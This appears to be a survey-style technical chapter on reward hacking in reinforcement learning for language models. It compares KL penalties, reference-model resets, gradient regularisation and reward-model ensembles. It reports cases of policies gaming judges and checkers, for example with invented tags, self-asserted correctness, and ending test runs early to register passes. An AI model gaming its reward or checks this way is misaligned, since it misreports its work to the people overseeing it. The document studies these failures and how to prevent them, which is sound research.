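A fixed KL penalty holds back useful new behaviour as well as exploits, so a run can stop improving while the model still has much to learn. Developers who wanted to train for thousands of steps therefore updated the reference model during the run or left the penalty out.

### How a small penalty can stall a run

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that training with automatic checkers tends to stall after a few hundred steps, because the policy diverges so far from a fixed reference model that the penalty outweighs the reward. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model trained in stages with β = 0.001. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back so strongly that its KL from the reference model fell rapidly towards zero.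 Scores on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, then hardly improved.

The formula for the best penalised policy doesn't predict this stall. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 1 can multiply the odds of a behaviour by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty should barely limit where training ends. The stall must therefore arise during training, before the policy reaches that endpoint. One possible cause is that the gradient from the reward is noisy, and disappears on prompts where all sampled responses score the same, while the penalty acts on every token of every response. If so, a run can get stuck far from the best policy.

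### Resetting the reference model

In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA introduced ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. It keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, which resets the measured divergence to zero. Each reset also clears the optimiser state accumulated from earlier updates.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, with the penalty weight β set to 0.0001. When they extended the first stage without a reset, scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. A reset restored progress, and training continued through eight stages and about 16,000 GPU-hours. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8%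 on logic puzzles.

Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong tags, even on easy puzzles. The rest can't be attributed to the resets alone, because between stages the researchers also added training data, introduced a penalty for responses that never ended, and changed the number of responses per prompt. They decided when to intervene by watching scores on problems taken from some of the benchmarks used to evaluate the model, so the results on those benchmarks are not fully independent of the training decisions.

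### Long runs with no penalty

Other developers removed the penalty altogether. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists several recipes that did so and still performed well, including DAPO and MiMo. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and also improved substantially. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, calls removal common practice and cites the Chinese model GLM-4.5 as a precedent. The Olmo 3 developers found that removing the penalty allowed freer updates without causing overoptimisation or instability.

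Developers have continued to drop the KL penalty in 2026. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were both trained without one. In his own team's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team removed it. These recipes still have a built-in limit on each update, like PPO's, but it only slows the drift from the starting model.

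Dropping the penalty may have given up little protection, because the version that GRPO normally uses is weaker than an exact KL penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compared how hard each version pushes back against a response that has become more common:

- exact KL penalty: β · ln(π/π_ref)
- usual GRPO version: β · (1 − π_ref/π)

The exact penalty pushes back harder the more common the response becomes. The GRPO version levels off at β, so it weakens relative to the exact penalty late in training, just when it matters most. In the two-behaviour example, if we treat each response as a single choice, the GRPO version lets the exploit's share p settle where

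p(1 − p) · Δ = β · (p − p₀)

With β = 0.2, and Δ = 1 and p₀ = 0.0001 as before, the exploit ends up in 80% of responses, compared with 1.5% under the exact penalty.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems without any penalty. The run lasted 7,400 steps and took 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours for ProRL. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The share it solved kept rising, and so did its score on AIME 2024. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, showed the same pattern over 7,100 steps.

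They also fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and used it to predict the rest of the run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. A curve of this shape can't turn down, so it couldn't have forecast a fall in performance. But a fall during the run would have caused a gap between the predicted and measured scores, and there was none.

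This is evidence against claim 2 as a general statement about long runs. The policy was free to drift, and it produced at least 15 million responses, at 2,048 or more per step. An exploit with a fixed probability of one in a million per response would have turned up about 15 times, giving training several chances to reinforce it. Yet performance on new problems improved throughout, so a long run is not enough by itself to make reward hacking take over.

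The result depends on a sound checker, however. The held-out problems would have exposed a policy that merely memorised training answers, but the researchers graded them the same way as the training problems, so a checker flaw that the policy could also exploit on new problems would have raised both scores. This is a small worry for competition mathematics, since a model can rarely guess the right final answer, although its reasoning may still be wrong. The worry is much greater when the checker is a test suite that a program can tamper with.

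Even with mathematics, Khatri and colleagues found that runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks, while their scores on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. An evaluation that closely resembles the training problems can therefore fail to show that a model has stopped improving more broadly.

The Olmo developers found a more direct conflict. When they trained only on prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, better scores on that task went with worse scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the conflict. About a fifth of the prompts in the mixture were chat prompts, and a language model judged the quality of the responses to them, so a policy could no longer gain by writing bad answers that followed the instructions. Runs on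 a single kind of task also reached a higher training reward than the mixed run without doing better on tests, which *Olmo 3* interprets as a sign of some reward hacking.

With the mixture, the final reinforcement learning stage raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on IFBench, a test with unfamiliar instructions, from 34.4 to 47.6. A later version, Olmo 3.1, reached 68.1. In a comparison of 1,000-step runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 72.7 to 74.1, but a programming score fell from 75.1 to 73.4. With only one run per setting, a difference that small may be due to chance.

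*JustRL* (2025) reports a 4,000-step run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a deliberately simple recipe. The training reward rose smoothly without any of the interventions that other teams used to get past plateaus. This is weaker evidence than rising scores on held-out problems, because the training reward would also rise if the model were exploiting the checker.

### What repeated resets add up to

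Resets keep a penalty in force at every step, so they may seem safer than having no penalty. But they weaken its effect on the end state. Suppose training reaches the best penalised policy in each round and then resets the reference model to that policy. The first round multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to normalisation. The second round multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k rounds,

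π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/(β/k) )

This is the best policy for a single round with a penalty of strength β/k, measured from the original model. Four rounds at β = 0.2 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.05.

In the two-behaviour example, each round adds Δ/β = 5 to the logit of the exploit's probability:

| Completed rounds at β = 0.2 | Equivalent single β | Share of responses using the exploit |
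|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.067 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 99.998% |

Resets let the exploit spread because the KL divergences measured in each round can add up to less than the divergence between the starting model and the final policy. That overall divergence is 9.2 nats, which at β = 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.84, more than the exploit could add to the reward. The divergences in the four rounds are only 0.06, 2.29, 0.36 and 0.003 nats, which total 2.7 and give a penalty of 0.54. Someone who monitors KL from the latest reference model would see almost no drift in the final round, when nearly every response uses the exploit.

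A larger β delays the exploit for more rounds but doesn't change the outcome. The exploit appears in more than half of responses once the number of rounds, k, exceeds about β · ln(1/p₀)/Δ, which is two rounds at β = 0.2 and ten at β = 1. If the resets continue indefinitely, β/k approaches zero and the end state is the same as without a penalty. With regular resets, a penalty that would otherwise change the end state therefore only delays the exploit.

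Whether a given number of resets does harm depends on the alternatives to the exploit. In the earlier example with a genuine solution worth 0.8, a second round at β = 0.2 would raise the share of genuine solutions from 73.9% to 97.9% and the share of exploits only from 0.4% to 1.4%. After ten rounds, 97.8% of responses would use the exploit. Resets can help for some time before they do harm, so early success isn't evidence that more resets will be safe.

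This calculation matters little for the run in *Scaling Up RL*. At β = 0.0001, the penalty allowed enormous changes in probability even in the first round, so it served mainly to keep training stable.

### Better results than the formula predicts

If resets only amounted to a weaker penalty, developers could get the same true reward by choosing a smaller β from the start. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that they couldn't. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model, and used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. They reset the reference every 200 steps. The gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's own this often:

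| Starting model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They tuned β separately for each method. With the smallest Pythia model, no fixed penalty they tried, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the results with resets.

Another experiment tested the β/k formula more closely by comparing resets at β = 0.3 with a single run at β = 0.06. Under the formula, the two are equivalent after five rounds. Their proxy rewards were similar by step 1,200, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept the original reference model and used β, then β/2, then β/3 and so on, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as the matching round of resets. This did better than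 a constant β but not as well as resets.

These results are consistent with the derivation. Both runs would have produced the same policy if they had reached their theoretical optimum, so the difference between them shows that at least one hadn't converged. It also shows that policies with similar proxy rewards can differ greatly in quality. In runs of this length, the path of training affects the resulting policy. The formula may still describe much longer runs, since this experiment stopped at 1,500 steps.

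The advantage of resets also didn't fully carry over to a second task, in which models followed general instructions and GPT-4.1 nano judged the responses. Resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty with a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% against 16.9%), slightly worse at 1.5 billion (27.1% against 27.6%) and clearly worse at 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%).

### Why sharp peaks tend to be errors

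Ackermann and colleagues explain the benefit through the shape of the proxy reward. Two responses that mean nearly the same thing should have nearly the same true reward, so if the proxy reward is far higher for one of them, it is probably wrong for at least one. A policy on a narrow peak of the proxy reward, where small changes to the policy would sharply lower its reward, is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. High reward on a broad, flat peak is more likely to reflect genuinely good responses.

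They make part of this argument precise. Assume that the true rewards of two responses differ by at most L times the distance between them. Take pairs no more than δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K > Lδ, and let P be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair. Then the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

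2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry function. Suppose Lδ is 0.1 and K is 2. People would prefer the better response at most 52% of the time, but the proxy predicts more than 88%. If a tenth of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.025. Flipping a coin, for comparison, gives a loss of 0.69.

The other part of the argument links the responses to the model's parameters. If small changes to the parameters barely lower the average proxy reward, the policy is unlikely to be on a narrow peak. Ackermann and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy whose actions are continuous and normally distributed. Text is neither continuous nor normally distributed, so for language models the argument depends on experiments.

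Those experiments fit the account. After each reset, the gradient of the proxy reward first grew, then shrank once the reward had stopped rising. As it shrank, random changes to the parameters did less damage to the proxy reward, and the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately. The next round therefore began in a region where the proxy was more reliable. This suggests waiting a while after the reward levels off before resetting. Longer rounds did give better results, but they took more training time.

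### Penalising steep gradients directly

If flatter regions are what helps, training can aim for them without resets. Gradient regularisation maximises

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the model's parameters, J(φ) is the policy's average proxy reward, and ‖∇J(φ)‖ measures how steeply that reward changes as the parameters change. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. No term ties the policy to a reference model, so it can drift as far as it likes.

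Computing this penalty exactly would be expensive, so each step uses an approximation:

1. Calculate the ordinary gradient from a batch of responses.
2. Move the parameters a tiny distance along that gradient and calculate it again, using the same responses.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to estimate how the steepness is changing, and correct the update accordingly.
4. Restore the original parameters and apply the corrected update.

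In one set of experiments, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the increase added only about 1% to the total time.

The clearest test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. The policy and the judge both had 1.5 billion parameters. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response for correctness from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues then measured real accuracy on test problems, and repeated the training with an automatic checker in place of the judge:

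| Training | Accuracy with the judge | Accuracy with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, training against the judge destroyed almost all of the model's ability to answer correctly. In similar runs with a smaller policy, the responses filled with unnecessary brackets and invented tags, which caused the judge to wrongly give them high scores. Both forms of regularisation prevented the collapse, but replacing the judge with a checker helped more than either. Even without regularisation, the policy trained with the checker did better than the best policy trained with the judge.

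The gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularisation is less certain than the collapse. Ackermann and colleagues report no repeated runs at this size, and they didn't tune the strength of either penalty for this task, though they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and used the better one. With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, they ran each method three times and found the same ranking: 20.7% without regularisation, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation.

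Gradient regularisation also helped in a 1,000-step run on harder mathematics problems, where a rule-based reward combined correctness with points for formatting. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at the end, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With it, both groups improved. The decline on the hardest problems without regularisation was small, and overall accuracy still ended well above the starting model's, so this result doesn't overturn the evidence from longer runs with checkers. But it shows that a correct checker doesn't guarantee steady progress on every kind of problem.

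Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could have peaks that are flat but wrong. Gradient regularisation might then encourage reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They saw no such case in their experiments, but some faulty checkers probably create them. If a program can end a test run early and still register a pass, it gets full marks whatever the rest of its code contains, so the exploit sits on a broad, flat peak. Mathematics poses a different problem for the theory. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so a sharp change in the proxy may be accurate.

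The objective gives no guarantee about the end state either. At the policy that maximises the proxy reward, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero and the policy remains optimal under the regularised objective for any γ. Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularisation does not move the optimum and can only change which policy training finds.

Training may still stop short of that optimum. Suppose the exploit in the two-behaviour example earns 1, ordinary attempts earn 0, and training adjusts only logit(p). The regularised objective is then p − γ · p²(1 − p)². With γ = 5, the exploit spreads from 0.01% of responses to nearly all of them. With γ = 10, it stops spreading at about 6%, although the objective would be higher at 100%. A genuine solution that started out equally rare would also stop at about 6%.

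The experiments with language models are too short to show which of these outcomes is typical. The main ones lasted 500 to 1,500 steps, and in the instruction-following task the researchers stopped runs early when performance peaked. The experiments show that gradient regularisation can prevent a collapse over that period, but not that reward hacking would stay rare over the 7,400 steps that Khatri and colleagues reached.

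## Combining several reward models and optimising for the worst case

Penalties on drift or steep gradients restrain the policy, but they don't identify the responses the proxy has misjudged. An ensemble, meaning several reward models that score the same response, can help identify some of them. Scores from separately trained models tend to be close for responses like those in their training data and to diverge for unfamiliar ones, so developers can treat divergence as a warning and lower the reward. This helps only with errors that differ between the models.

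### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give a response y the scores r₁(y) to r_k(y). Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning them into one reward:

- mean: m(y) = (1/k) · Σ rᵢ(y)
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- mean minus variance: m(y) − λ · (1/k) · Σ ( rᵢ(y) − m(y) )², where λ sets the price of disagreement

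For example, suppose that five models all give an ordinary attempt a score of 0. An exploit is slightly worse and deserves −0.2, but it fools some of the models into giving it 2. With λ = 0.5, the exploit's reward is:

| Models fooled | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| One of five | 0.24 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Four of five | 1.56 | −0.20 | 1.17 |
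| All five | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training reinforces the exploit whenever its combined reward is above 0. One fooled model is enough to cause this if the scores are averaged, but taking the minimum prevents it as long as one model scores the exploit correctly. However, the minimum also blocks good responses. If a response deserves 2 and one model wrongly gives it −0.2, the scores are the same as in the "four of five" row, so no rule for combining scores can separate the two cases.

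Taking the minimum also only makes sense if the reward models' scores are comparable. In the Bradley–Terry model only differences between scores matter, so one reward model might score two responses 0 and 1 while another scores them 10 and 11. The minimum would then always come from the first model, and the second would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to reward model training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

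### Early results with small reward models

Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Most proxies had 44 million parameters. Because human judges often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed.

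The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Optimising the ensemble's minimum score or using the variance rule led to no observed overoptimisation with either type of label, but optimising the mean score led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

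Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule each reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of strength 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably.

Disagreement among the reward models helps to explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that the models disagreed about.

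Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models that were identical except for the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with members that differed only in fine-tuning and one with members that also differed in pretraining.

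All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they favoured different responses under optimisation. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they didn't. Ensembles of separately pretrained models also worked better. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining.

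The same larger model scored policies after reinforcement learning. These are its scores for a dialogue task, with proxies of 220 million parameters combined by the mean:

| KL penalty | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakens, quality falls in every column, but the separately pretrained ensemble reaches a higher peak and loses less. With 3-billion-parameter proxies, that ensemble was still improving at the weakest penalty, 0.01, while the single model had begun to decline. The larger model may overrate these policies because it was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons showed quality falling in more cases as the policy drifted.

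### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that worked against whole ensembles. In the dialogue task, list-style answers rose to about half of all responses, though they made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Models trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied more of the original text, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Separate pretraining prevented none of this, probably because reward models trained on the same comparisons can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and so agree even on responses very unlike their training data.

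A short calculation shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each model's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. We can split each error into a shared part with variance ρ and an individual part with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging k models leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by k:

error variance of the mean = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

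| Number of models | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At ρ = 0.3, five models reduce the variance only as much as 2.3 independent ones would, and no number of models can reduce it more than 3.3 independent ones would. Coste and colleagues also saw little difference between four models and five. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a convergence rate for the average of reward models from repeated training runs, which helps explain why ensembles work. But this average converges to the mean of the reward models that the training procedure produces, which may itself be wrong.

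An ensemble whose models agree more can be less accurate, because disagreement doesn't reveal the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the average disagreement, measured as the variance among the k scores, is (1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. With five models and ρ = 0.3, disagreement is 0.56 and the mean score has an error variance of 0.44. At ρ = 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 while the error variance rises to 0.92.

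They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify a shared error. Suppose every model gives lists an extra point. The scores would be the same whether lists really are one point better or all the models overrate them by one point. Finding out which is true takes outside evidence, such as human review or an exact checker.

A stronger judge is an imperfect source of this evidence, because random errors in its scores look like an error that all the ensemble's members share. To correct for this, Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures with independent errors. They calculate each member's error against both measures, then take the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the measures' own noise. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice of measures, since their errors are unlikely to be independent.

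The calculation also shows how far averaging can postpone trouble. If best-of-n uses the average score and the errors have normal or lighter tails, the score overstates the chosen response's quality on average by at most

√( 2 · v · ln n )

where v is the error variance of the mean. For a single model with v = 1, this limit reaches 3.0 at n = 100. Five models with ρ = 0.3 reach the same limit at about n = 35,000, and an unlimited number of models at about 4.6 million. The limit keeps growing with n in every case. It concerns how much the score exaggerates quality, so it doesn't by itself imply that true reward will fall. It also assumes that errors stay the same size however large n is, whereas shared errors may grow as a policy moves towards unfamiliar text.

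### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

Running five separate reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one reward model three output layers, each producing its own score. Over 15 epochs of PPO, this reduced the overoptimisation that appeared with a single score. But the three scores come from the same underlying network, so they can easily share errors.

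Weight averaging combines the parameters of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that earlier work used this method to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar responses. The paper's own method merges specialised parts of a reward model into one.

If scores depended linearly on the parameters, averaging the parameters would give exactly the same result as averaging the scores. The dependence is roughly linear for networks that start from the same pretrained model and change only a little in fine-tuning, so weight averaging should remove much the same errors as the mean rule and leave the shared ones in place. It also produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging had used only models with the same pretraining, which in their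 experiments formed the less effective kind of ensemble.

### Whether ensembles delay exploits or prevent them

The five-model example shows how the end state depends on both the scoring rule and the KL penalty. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.01% of responses, everything else is an ordinary attempt, and training continues until the exploit's share settles:

| Reward | No KL penalty | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
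| Single model, fooled | 100% | 99.998% |
| Mean, one of five fooled | 100% | 0.11% |
| Minimum, one of five fooled | 0% | 0.001% |
| Any of the three rules, all five fooled | 100% | 99.998% |

Without a penalty, averaging the reward models' scores only delays the exploit. The exploit's advantage shrinks from 2 to 0.24, so it spreads about eight times more slowly in the simple gradient model used earlier, but it still takes over. GRPO would remove this delay because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. With a penalty, the smaller advantage keeps the exploit rare permanently. Using the lowest score prevents the exploit with or without a penalty, unless the exploit fools every model.

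The published experiments are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues extended one set of runs to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01, and gold scores stayed stable with the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength, roughly until the policy settled, so their table compares end states. In both studies, combining an ensemble with a fixed penalty improved the end state and did more than delay overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, the policy overoptimised even when trained on the lowest of the five models' scores, which suggests that it found errors common to all five.

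More recently, Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the answers. A language model read each solution, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. In the main experiment, the policy graded its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer or simply asserted that it was correct.

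Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging logarithms already gives extra weight to low probabilities. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had assigned it 31%. The reward rose more smoothly with four judges, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

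Their training objective had no KL penalty, so averaging should only delay an exploit, and the result supports claim 3 for averaging without a penalty. It also shows that models from different families, with more varied training than Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, can still share an exploitable weakness. It doesn't show what would have happened if they had used the minimum of the four judges' scores instead of the average, or had added a KL penalty.

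Showing the judge the correct answer on a small share of problems helped more than adding three judges. When Rentschler and Roberts did this on 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. So few answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes". Suppose an exploit raises that probability from 95% to 99% when the judge hasn't been shown the answer, which adds 0.04 to the reward. If the judge has been shown the answer and assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, the reward is −6.9. Even on 1% of problems, this loss outweighs the gain on the other 99%.

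### Preparing for every plausible true reward

The minimum rule protects against the worst of a few trained models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead considers every true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the starting model, which is the condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across these rewards. They include rewards that every model in an ensemble would misjudge, so the approach does not depend on disagreement between models.

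The worst case has an exact formula. Measure every gain in standard deviations under the starting model, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward. The smallest possible gain in true reward is then

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

We can derive this by splitting the true reward into two parts. The first is r times the proxy, which contributes r · g. The second is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The true reward is lowest when the second part falls as much as the drift allows. The total drift is √χ², and raising the proxy uses g of it. By Pythagoras's theorem, this leaves √(χ² − g²) to lower the second part, which can therefore fall by at most √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

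Laidlaw and colleagues' bound deducts the full √χ², so it is more pessimistic than the new formula. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, their bound guaranteed a gain of 0.375, while the exact worst case is 0.46. But both are positive exactly when g is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ². The new formula can therefore change which policy looks best, but it doesn't guarantee that any additional policies are better than the starting model.

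Like Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, this one holds for runs of any length but depends on a correct r and an accurate estimate of drift. In some of the experiments, more thorough training of the network that estimates drift greatly reduced visits to situations the starting model never reaches, so poor estimates of drift caused part of the problem with earlier results.

The method had the best worst-case reward in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a language model, which is unsurprising because it maximises worst-case reward. Its true reward was only competitive with that of Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In the language model test, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting model and had a lower worst-case reward than the new method.

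There is still no principled way to choose r. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment. Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' selection, this method doesn't use the true reward, but it doesn't show that the chosen r is right. For the language model, they chose 0.4. At that value, g must be at least 92% of √χ² before the formula guarantees any improvement.

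A narrower set of possible rewards allows less pessimism. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task, and that only the weights are uncertain. This version did best when the worst-case rewards used the features from training, but it did less well when they used features absent from training. Designers whose proxy has left something out are usually in the latter situation.

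### Whether a cautious start can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three penalty strengths, then continued with reinforcement learning against the mean score of three reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics problems:

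| DPO penalty β | Reported reward-hacking damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Their explanation is that a strong penalty makes the model's responses less varied, so later training quickly exploits the reward models' weaknesses. If this were true in general, a countermeasure in one phase of training could make reward hacking start earlier in the next.

The evidence for it is weak. Three results would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so the order alone can't justify the reported significance level below 0.05. The three runs also differed in both their starting points and the penalty in the reinforcement learning phase, which was proportional to the same β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a cautious start from that of the later penalty.

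The measure of damage is also unreliable. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and add up the positive gaps. For most of training the gap was negative, meaning that accuracy had risen proportionally more than the proxy reward. In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap reached about −3 million, most likely because the measured accuracy started at zero, so later accuracies were divided by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If so, a gap of −3 million would correspond to an accuracy of about 36%, a large improvement.

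The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. The variety of responses was almost the same in all three models after DPO, although the paper's derivation implies that a stronger penalty should increase it. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the responses moved closer to the reward models' training data. A better test would keep the later penalty the same in every run, repeat each run several times and report accuracy directly.

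## How an exploit takes hold during training

A reward model can overrate many responses by slightly different amounts, so a policy optimised against it tends to drift gradually towards those errors. An automatic checker, however, often returns only a pass or a fail. With such a checker, a program that almost exploits a flaw gets no more reward than an honest attempt that fails, so training can't reinforce the exploit until a response passes. That response then gets full marks, and the same exploit may work on every problem with the same flaw. Checkers therefore often fail through a single exploit that starts out rare and then spreads, sometimes after a long period in which training looks healthy.

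### Errors that a policy can trigger

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the risk of an exploit depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce a checker's error than on the checker's overall error rate. In one experiment it cites, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. The reversals favoured no particular behaviour, so the policy had nothing to exploit.

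In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately flawed checker that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy rose and then levelled off. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

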